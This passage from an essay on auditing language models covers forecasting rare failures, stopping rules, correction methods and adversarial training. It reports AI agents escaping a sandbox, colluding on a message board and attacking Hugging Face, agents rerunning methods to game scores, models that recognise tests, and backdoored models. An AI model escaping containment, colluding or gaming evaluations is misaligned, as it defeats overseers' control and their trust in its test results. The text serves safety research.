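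A third tool relies on near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt that has produced a safe reply may produce a harmful one if somebody tries it often enough. They call the chance of a harmful reply the prompt's elicitation probability, p. They measure it for every prompt in a test set, take the ten highest values, and extrapolate to the worst prompt in a much larger set. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line:

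log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where ψ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and a and b come from the ten riskiest prompts. The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the harmful reply once in 1,000 tries (10^−3), and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 100 tries (10^−2). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a probability of 10^−1.33, or about 4.6%. The next step gives about 13% for the worst in 100,000.

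Small probabilities add up across prompts, as they do across retries. If each of 10,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using older Claude models. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, this fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fifty-fold, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

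Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but misses other harmful replies. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and counted any that contained a key term. Their predictions of when the worst prompt's probability of producing such a reply would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

The forecasts were also used to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing test prompts. They identified the better model in 63% of cases, while always picking the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The gain is modest but available before either model has produced a failure.

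### What search, triggers and concealment do to the estimates

Red-team prompts are chosen to find failures, so they aren't a random sample of real use. If an auditor writes 3,000 hostile prompts and the model passes them all, its failure rate among ordinary users may well be below 0.1%, but those passes don't establish that. A model that flatters anxious users could pass every hostile prompt and still fail thousands of times a day.

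Search can distort the Good–Turing estimate even more. Suppose the auditor has seen 12 kinds of failure once each in 1,000 tests, and then tries ten variations of each successful prompt, all of which produce the same kind of failure as the original. After 1,120 tests, no kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimate drops from 1.2% to zero, even though she has learned nothing about the kinds she hasn't found.

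The forecasts have the same limitation. If the ten riskiest prompts come from a search, the forecast describes what more of the same search would produce. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in use, and can miss others because it explores the wrong kind of input. An auditor who wants both a failure rate and a thorough search should set aside a random sample of realistic prompts and keep its results separate.

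Suppose instead that a trigger appears in one real use in a million and always causes the failure. A random sample of 3,000 prompts has a 0.3% chance of including it. The 0.1% limit is still correct, but the model will fail about ten times in ten million uses, which may be unacceptable if each failure is severe. The trigger adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the Good–Turing figure. A forecast might also miss the trigger, because it extrapolates from prompts that don't contain it. If risk rises smoothly across those prompts but jumps from almost zero to one when the trigger is present, the ten highest values won't reveal the jump.

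The most serious problem is a model that recognises tests, because all three tools assume that behaviour in tests reflects behaviour in real use. Even three million clean tests are then compatible with any failure rate in real use. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the model. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, which may also make tests harder to recognise. Their method can also run on live traffic after release, where the same-source assumption is more plausible.

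### Whether alignment can be predicted at all

In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) offer a more general argument for doubting predictions about a model's behaviour. They treat writing a reply as a guessing game in which the model decides, token by token, what belongs in the safest possible answer. The Littlestone dimension of a set of possible answers is the number of mistakes that even the best player can't avoid in the worst case. Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved in 2017 that, under an accepted assumption about computational difficulty, no fast algorithm can approximate this number for every such set. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that someone who can only prompt the model, and doesn't have the full safe answers, can't predict how many mistakes it will make and has to generate the reply and inspect it.

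This argument concerns the difficulty of calculating a worst-case bound and doesn't depend on the number of tests, so it doesn't prove that finite testing can't predict alignment. An auditor can estimate how often a model fails without such a bound, just as someone who can't predict the next roll of a die can estimate how often it lands on six by rolling it 3,000 times.

The hardness result is also limited to the worst case. It rules out a fast method that works for every set of answers, but the sets that real training produces may be easier. The framework also counts any departure from one preferred answer as a "mistake", whereas an auditor wants to know whether a reply is harmful. In one of Spelda and Stritecky's own trials, GPT-4o gave a much longer answer in different words, and they judged it safe.

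Their evidence is a few prompts to four models, all about one question on the Littlestone dimension itself, which they treat as if it were forbidden. They still think a responsible developer gains from testing and repairing a model, because the same difficulty hinders attackers. This seems too reassuring, since an attacker can try prompts until one works without calculating any bound, though they do concede that attacks remain possible. They are more convincing about the case where an attacker has poisoned a model's training data with a secret trigger. The difficulty then favours the attacker, because the auditor doesn't know the trigger.

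### What OpenAI had tested before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The published accounts support a narrower claim than that a clean result turned out to be wrong.

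In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI writes that it had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran. The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in a service the sandbox could reach. The sandbox validation is the only positive result the company reports that later proved insufficient, and it concerned containment, not the model's behaviour.

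OpenAI had much less evidence about how the model would behave in these tests. The company had invested in monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they did not run on these evaluations and so produced no result. According to OpenAI's technical report, this monitoring had focused on internal coding work rather than research workloads. OpenAI also created only after the incident its test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this evaluation. None of this shows that the model had passed a thorough alignment audit.

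The earlier observations weren't clean either. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled a further incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios summarised this as OpenAI missing and failing to act on several warning signs (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). An auditor should ask what staff saw outside the formal tests before relying on the absence of known failures.

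METR's account is not an independent check on OpenAI's statements about its earlier tests. Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at July 7 to 13, left out the earlier incidents in training, and did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

The incident shows how much a failure rate can depend on test conditions. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason. A test of short, solvable tasks would probably have shown much less of this behaviour.

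In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a released product. If 3,000 clean tests in the product set-up put an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate, a hundredfold difference would mean the rate in the research set-up could be as high as 10%. OpenAI now plans to run alignment evaluations on models it uses only internally, and to audit for new kinds of misalignment that its existing tests may miss.

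### When another test is worth its cost

The auditor can use the quantities from Bayes' rule to decide when to stop. Let π now be the current probability of an undiscovered failure, and d the chance that the next test finds it if it is there. Let L be the harm that finding it would prevent, which is less than the total harm if the correction might not work. Let c be the cost of the test, including any delay. The test finds a failure with probability πd and so prevents an expected πdL of harm. It is worth running if

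πdL > c, or equivalently πd > c/L.

If one unit of testing costs $50,000 and finding the failure would prevent $5 million of harm, she should continue as long as the next unit has more than a 1% chance of finding it. The table is based on the invented detection figures for A, B and C, a starting probability of 20%, equal probabilities for the three structures, and clean results on every test so far.

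| Next unit | Probability of a failure before it | Chance that it finds one | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 6.0% | $300,000 |
| B | 14.9% | 5.3% | $266,000 |
| C | 10.1% | 4.7% | $233,000 |
| A again | 5.7% | 1.7% | $86,000 |
| B again | 4.1% | 1.5% | $73,000 |
| C again | 2.7% | 1.2% | $61,000 |
| A a third time | 1.5% | 0.4% | $22,000 |

She should stop after six units, because the seventh costs $50,000 and prevents only $22,000 of expected harm.

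The result changes if she again assumes a 50% chance that her methods would miss any failure that exists. Each test is then worth about half as much at the start, and a fourth unit would prevent only about $39,000 of expected harm. She should stop sooner, after three units, even though the probability of a failure is still 13.4%, about nine times what remained when she had more faith in her methods.

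This is a sensible rule for spending money on A, B and C, but a bad one for approving a release. The remaining failure accounts for about $670,000 of expected preventable harm, which the developer must weigh separately against the benefits of release. The money may also do more good elsewhere. If access to the model's internals gave her a 30% chance of finding a failure that A, B and C can't detect, the first unit of that work would prevent about $160,000 of expected harm.

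The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the $5 million would want each unit to have a 10% chance of success, so it wouldn't pay for even the first one. An outside auditor or regulator should therefore ask which losses went into L.

Like greedy selection, the rule accounts for only the next step, so it can undervalue clues useful for later tests. She should stop only when no sequence of further tests within her budget is worth the total resources it would use.

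An auditor who is already finding failures through random sampling doesn't need π and d separately, because the Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next test finds a new kind of failure. If that chance is 1.2% and finding each new kind prevents $10,000 of harm, another test is worth $120. If running a test and reading the reply costs $50, she should continue until the estimate falls below 0.5%, which corresponds to five kinds of failure that each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests.

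## Choosing a correction without knowing the cause of the failure

Finding a failure is only useful if the developer can correct it. Suppose the auditor's investigator agent has found 200 conversations in which the model abandons a correct answer because the user insists on a wrong one. The developer trains the model on better replies to those conversations, and afterwards the model keeps its correct answer in all 200.

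That result has three possible explanations. The model may have stopped giving in to insistent users. It may have learned the right replies to those conversations and close variations, and still give in elsewhere. Or it may have lost only the visible signs of the failure, such as writing "you're right", and still tailor its advice to what the user wants to hear.

| What the training removed | The 200 conversations | Conversations on new subjects | Reading the internals, or retraining a copy |
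|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | Pass | Pass | Little trace of it |
| Only those examples | Pass | Fail | Traces remain |
| Only its visible signs | Pass | May pass | Traces remain |

The developer therefore faces a second choice that is difficult for the same reason as the first. If human raters rewarded agreement during training, changing the training rewards may fix the problem. If the model loses track of its own answer in long conversations, it may need practice with long conversations. The 200 transcripts would look much the same in either case.

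*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier language models that kept specific problems after adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well on inputs designed to make it fail. These problems lay outside the range of attacks used in training. The paper also cites a comparison of fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around abilities that stay the same underneath. AuditBench deliberately removed visible signs of its models' behaviours by training the models not to admit to them, and the behaviours remained.

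### An automated search for corrections

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how AI agents searched for corrections to ten known failures, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, leaks of private information, and prompt injection. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code. They were not allowed to train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and another model checked their code for violations.

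For each benchmark, the score starts from the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product.

Suppose method A closes 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, and method B closes 0.3 on each. Their ordinary averages are 0.43 and 0.30, but both have a geometric mean of 0.30. If A made no progress on its weakest benchmark, its ordinary average would fall only to 0.40, but its geometric mean would fall to zero. A method that improves results on only one benchmark therefore scores zero. In one restricted run on sycophancy, the best method closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark but only about 1% on another,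 and its overall score was 4.5%.

The rule is too strict when a search covers many failures, because a single failure with little room for improvement could reduce every score to zero. For runs on all ten failures together, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean over the failures that improved and multiplied it by the fraction of failures that improved. A method that closes half the gap on one failure and leaves the other nine unchanged scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

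### Results on tests outside the search

Each of the ten failures also had one held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. On all ten, the method with the highest search score beat the untrained model. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then took the leading methods, picked the one that did best on the held-out benchmark, and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which also improved.

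The study also used Petri to audit models trained with the chosen methods, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. These audits are the cleanest evidence in the study because Petri, unlike the held-out benchmark, was not used to choose the methods. They are not fully independent, since Claude models wrote the corrections, conducted the audits and judged them. Each audit also started from a description of the target failure.

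The searches with only one benchmark went much worse. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents were optimising. On two others they had not seen, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the training did harm on one of them. The researchers repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), each optimising a different benchmark. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but on the tests they had not seen, the average change for each team's winning method was within 0.03 of zero.

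Many of these methods raised the score by teaching the model to refuse more. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would have picked a method that failed the check.

More training examples didn't generally help either. On sycophancy, the best method from agents limited to supervised fine-tuning closed 4.5% of the gap when they could use almost any data and 6.0% when they could use only public data. Allowing one extra training objective, in which the model learns to match its own answers from conversations without pressure, raised the best result to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. These are single runs on one small model, but they suggest that a developer whose correction works poorly should try a different way of training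 before collecting more examples.

### The best of 150 noisy scores

Each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and some of its lead was probably luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score would average about 2.65 standard errors above the mean. When a model gets half the questions right on a 200-question benchmark, its score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best of 150 methods with no effect would appear to gain about nine points.

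The geometric mean makes this less likely, because a useless method would have to be lucky on every benchmark at once. The held-out result for the method with the highest search score doesn't have this bias, because nobody used that test to choose the method. Chen and colleagues raise the problem when they compare the agents with people. The best automated method beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which there were human ideas, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores.

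Some agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent reran the same method hoping for a better score. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result.

The last part of the search may also have added little. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10 in Petri's audit, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method reduced this to 5.4 and the top-ranked method reduced it to 5.7, which is no real difference. The lowest-ranked method raised it to 8.1, even though its benchmark score was slightly positive. Results for prompt injection levelled off in a similar way. The researchers audited only four methods for each of the two failures, so this is at most a hint, but a developer who already has a decent correction might do better to spend the remaining money checking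 that correction than searching for another.

The corrections for all ten failures also made the models worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the failures. These methods passed the check on general abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In a joint search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable method scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

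The study's most important limit for the auditor is that all ten failures were already characterised. Each had several public benchmarks, and the researchers picked target models with substantial room to improve on every one. They list unknown and rare failures as the first problem for future work, because the agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark. If she has found a previously undescribed secret loyalty, someone must build tests for it before such a search can begin.

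### When nobody can check the answers

Building a test is even harder when nobody knows the right answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. "Elicitation" in their title means obtaining truthful answers from a model, which is narrower than the usual sense.

Some of the techniques the researchers tested look for answers that are consistent with one another, for example by requiring opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. Others train the model on an easy task with known answers, such as saying which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the training carries over to a hard task. The researchers knew the correct answers to the hard questions but used them only for scoring.

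The first challenge was a feature more prominent in the model than truth. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most techniques lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. In another test, most techniques sorted political statements by political leaning, even though the prompt was about whether they were factually correct. The maths result should worry a developer who wants to correct sycophancy this way, because the technique may learn to follow a character's opinion, which is the failure she is trying to remove.

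The second challenge was a lopsided training set. The researchers tested whether the techniques could tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. They measured how often a technique ranked a random malicious sequence as worse than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Only the technique trained on the easy task ever scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger of two models but 0.67 with the smaller. Lopsided sets hurt performance less on maths problems, where some techniques did well after training only on wrong solutions.

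The third test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good technique would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but every technique tested was about equally confident about both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary from March 2026, adds that one technique marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

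No technique did well on all three challenges, and none was reliable on any of them. Combining techniques helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, and did not test methods that fine-tune the model, so their results don't contradict the August study. The two studies differ mainly in whether anybody could measure success. Where nobody can, a bad correction may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing such techniques in advance on data that contains these difficulties.

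### Training for failures that nobody has found

A developer can also try to correct failures before anyone finds them. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary (usually an algorithm) alters the model's input to make it fail, and the model learns to behave well anyway. In latent adversarial training, the adversary alters the model's internal activations. Training looks for weights that make this sum as small as possible:

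Σ max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with δ no larger than ε

f is the part of the model before a chosen layer, g is the part after it, and δ is the disturbance the adversary adds between them. L measures how far the output is from the desired output y. For each example x, the adversary picks the δ within the limit ε that makes L largest, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce L with that δ in place.

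Perturbing a model's activations is appealing because the adversary doesn't need to know what triggers the failure. A password may be almost impossible to guess, but a small change to the right activations might cause the same behaviour.

To test this, Casper and colleagues planted trojans (behaviours that appear only with a particular trigger) in three models and trained the models on data without the triggers. On an image classifier, they combined ordinary accuracy and robustness in one measure. Latent training improved this measure by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for new kinds of attack and for trojans triggered by a pasted patch. For trojans triggered by a natural feature of the picture, the improvement was only 1.5% larger. On a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%.

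The results for a language model, Llama 2 7B, were less encouraging. The researchers planted the same eight trojans in two experiments with different training data. Latent training removed them better in one experiment, and ordinary adversarial training did better in the other. Some settings of both methods made a trojan more entrenched, which the researchers could detect because they knew the triggers. A developer trying to remove an unknown trojan would not know which experiment her case resembled or whether the training had entrenched the trojan further.

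Casper and colleagues also found latent adversarial training less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes how later researchers aimed it at particular harmful behaviours. This makes the method easier to direct but gives up some of its original purpose, because somebody has to specify the behaviour first.

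*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) calls latent training one of the most effective defences, but notes that it can make a model less useful and needs many harmful prompts. The paper's version trains on 66 statements from personality psychology instead. The paper reports almost no successful attacks from direct requests or five jailbreak methods, with 75 times fewer examples than the standard version. The result is striking because none of the statements are about harm, but five methods are a small sample of what an attacker might try.

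*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that all these versions, including its own, explore only straight-line directions close to the model's normal states, because they work by adding a disturbance to the activations. Real jailbreaks probably follow more complicated patterns.

### Training against an attacker that learns

OpenAI used a different method, in which the attacker improves during training. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained one model to find prompt injections while training several others to resist them and still complete their tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new kinds of attack. OpenAI then used the attacker's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6.

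For that training, the researchers used only the weaker half of the attacks, ranked by how often they worked, and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each type of task, such as web search, and all tasks in which the model works as a coding agent. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in the group where it did best. Errors in the labels and scoring sometimes made a perfect result impossible.

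The model had never seen these attacks or scenarios, so this is good evidence that the training generalized beyond its examples. But close to half the attacks in the worst group may still have worked after the correction.

Two other results look better but need careful interpretation. When GPT-Red generated new attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a weakness that GPT-Red never looks for would not show up. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for that competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. But these were stored attacks on older models, and their writers had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

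GPT-Red found working attacks in more of the competition's scenarios than the human testers did, but Wallace and colleagues don't claim that it can replace people. They write that humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. They also gave it less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content. Like the August study, the project started from a known kind of failure.

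A 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, cited by Wallace and colleagues, found that defences that looked strong in fixed tests did much worse against testers who adapted to them. After a correction, the auditor should therefore be told what the developer changed and search again with at least the original budget.

She can compare how many conversations the two searches take. Suppose she needed about 40 on average to find a case of the model giving in before the correction. If a new search takes about 45, the training probably removed little beyond the original examples, even if all 200 now pass. If it takes 4,000, the failure is still there, but about a hundred times harder to find. Whether that is good enough depends on how harmful the failure is and how many people use the model.

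### Corrections that fail together

No single correction is reliable, so a developer may use several in the hope that one works where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on whether they fail in the same circumstances. If ten safeguards each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that they all fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if they fail independently, but 0.1 if they always fail in the same circumstances.

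Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between, but even a modest shared weakness matters a lot. Suppose each safeguard fails 10% of the time, and half of those failures come from one circumstance that defeats all of them. Three safeguards then fail together about 5% of the time, and ten fail together about as often. As with tests that share a blind spot, adding more safeguards of the same kind barely helps.

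Dung and Mai assessed seven ways of training safe models against seven circumstances that could make them fail. The table gives part of their assessment. Learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, and learning from AI feedback uses another model to judge the answers. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the activations that correspond to a concept such as honesty.

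| Circumstance | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model hides bad aims from early in training | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The model generalises badly from its safety training | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

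The cheap methods that companies can easily add to their current training share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. Bad generalisation threatens six of the seven methods, and it can also limit a correction to the examples used to make it. The exception is a proposal for AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, but such AI would probably be much less capable for the foreseeable future.

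These entries are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory, so the entries don't give the probability that any two methods fail together. Dung and Mai also warn that training on a model's internal representations might teach it to deceive more effectively. If that happened, the correction would remove the signs that the auditor needs to check whether it worked. The auditor should therefore ask which tools the developer used during training, because a deception probe is much weaker evidence if it helped to train the model.

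### Separating the tests used to find, select and verify

In the auditor's example, the developer used the same 200 conversations to find the failure, train the correction and check whether it worked. A better procedure uses different conversations for each task.

1. Before any training, the auditor divides the conversations by subject and sets some subjects aside. If she divided them at random, near-copies would end up on both sides, and a model that had learned only the examples could pass.
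2. The developer tries several corrections, preferably with different training objectives. He scores them on at least three tests of the failure with a geometric mean, and drops any that damage ordinary abilities or make the model refuse harmless requests.
3. He takes the leading few and chooses between them on the subjects that the auditor set aside. Because this test has now influenced the choice, its result for the winner is likely to be a little too good.
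4. The auditor verifies the winner with a method from a different family than the ones that found the failure and guided the training. After an investigator agent and a set of prompts, she could use human testers, read the internals or fine-tune a copy. She runs the same check on the uncorrected model, to confirm that the method can detect the failure at all.

Fine-tuning a copy of the corrected model is especially useful if she suspects the correction removed only the visible signs of the failure. She can train the copy on a few examples of the old behaviour and see how quickly it returns. Almost any model will learn the behaviour with enough training, so she also needs to train a similar model that never had it, for comparison. If the behaviour appears much faster in the corrected model, the correction probably never removed it. Kane and colleagues' comparison between training a small share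 of the weights and training all of them could serve the same purpose.

Verifying a correction with a different family of methods isn't automatically better, since white-box tools did poorly on AuditBench's hardest models. If the chosen method finds nothing in the uncorrected model, the auditor should choose another before checking the corrected model.

In a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri to score more than 50 attempts. The best attempt closed 65% of the gap, close to the released model's 72%. Petri was a separate verification test in the main study, but here the agent was searching for training data that improved the Petri score, so another test is needed to confirm the result.

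The same thing happens more slowly when a correction fails verification and the developer tries again. If a useless correction has a 5% chance of passing the auditor's final test by luck, the chance that at least one of ten useless corrections passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The auditor should therefore prepare several verification tests at the start and use a new one for each correction.
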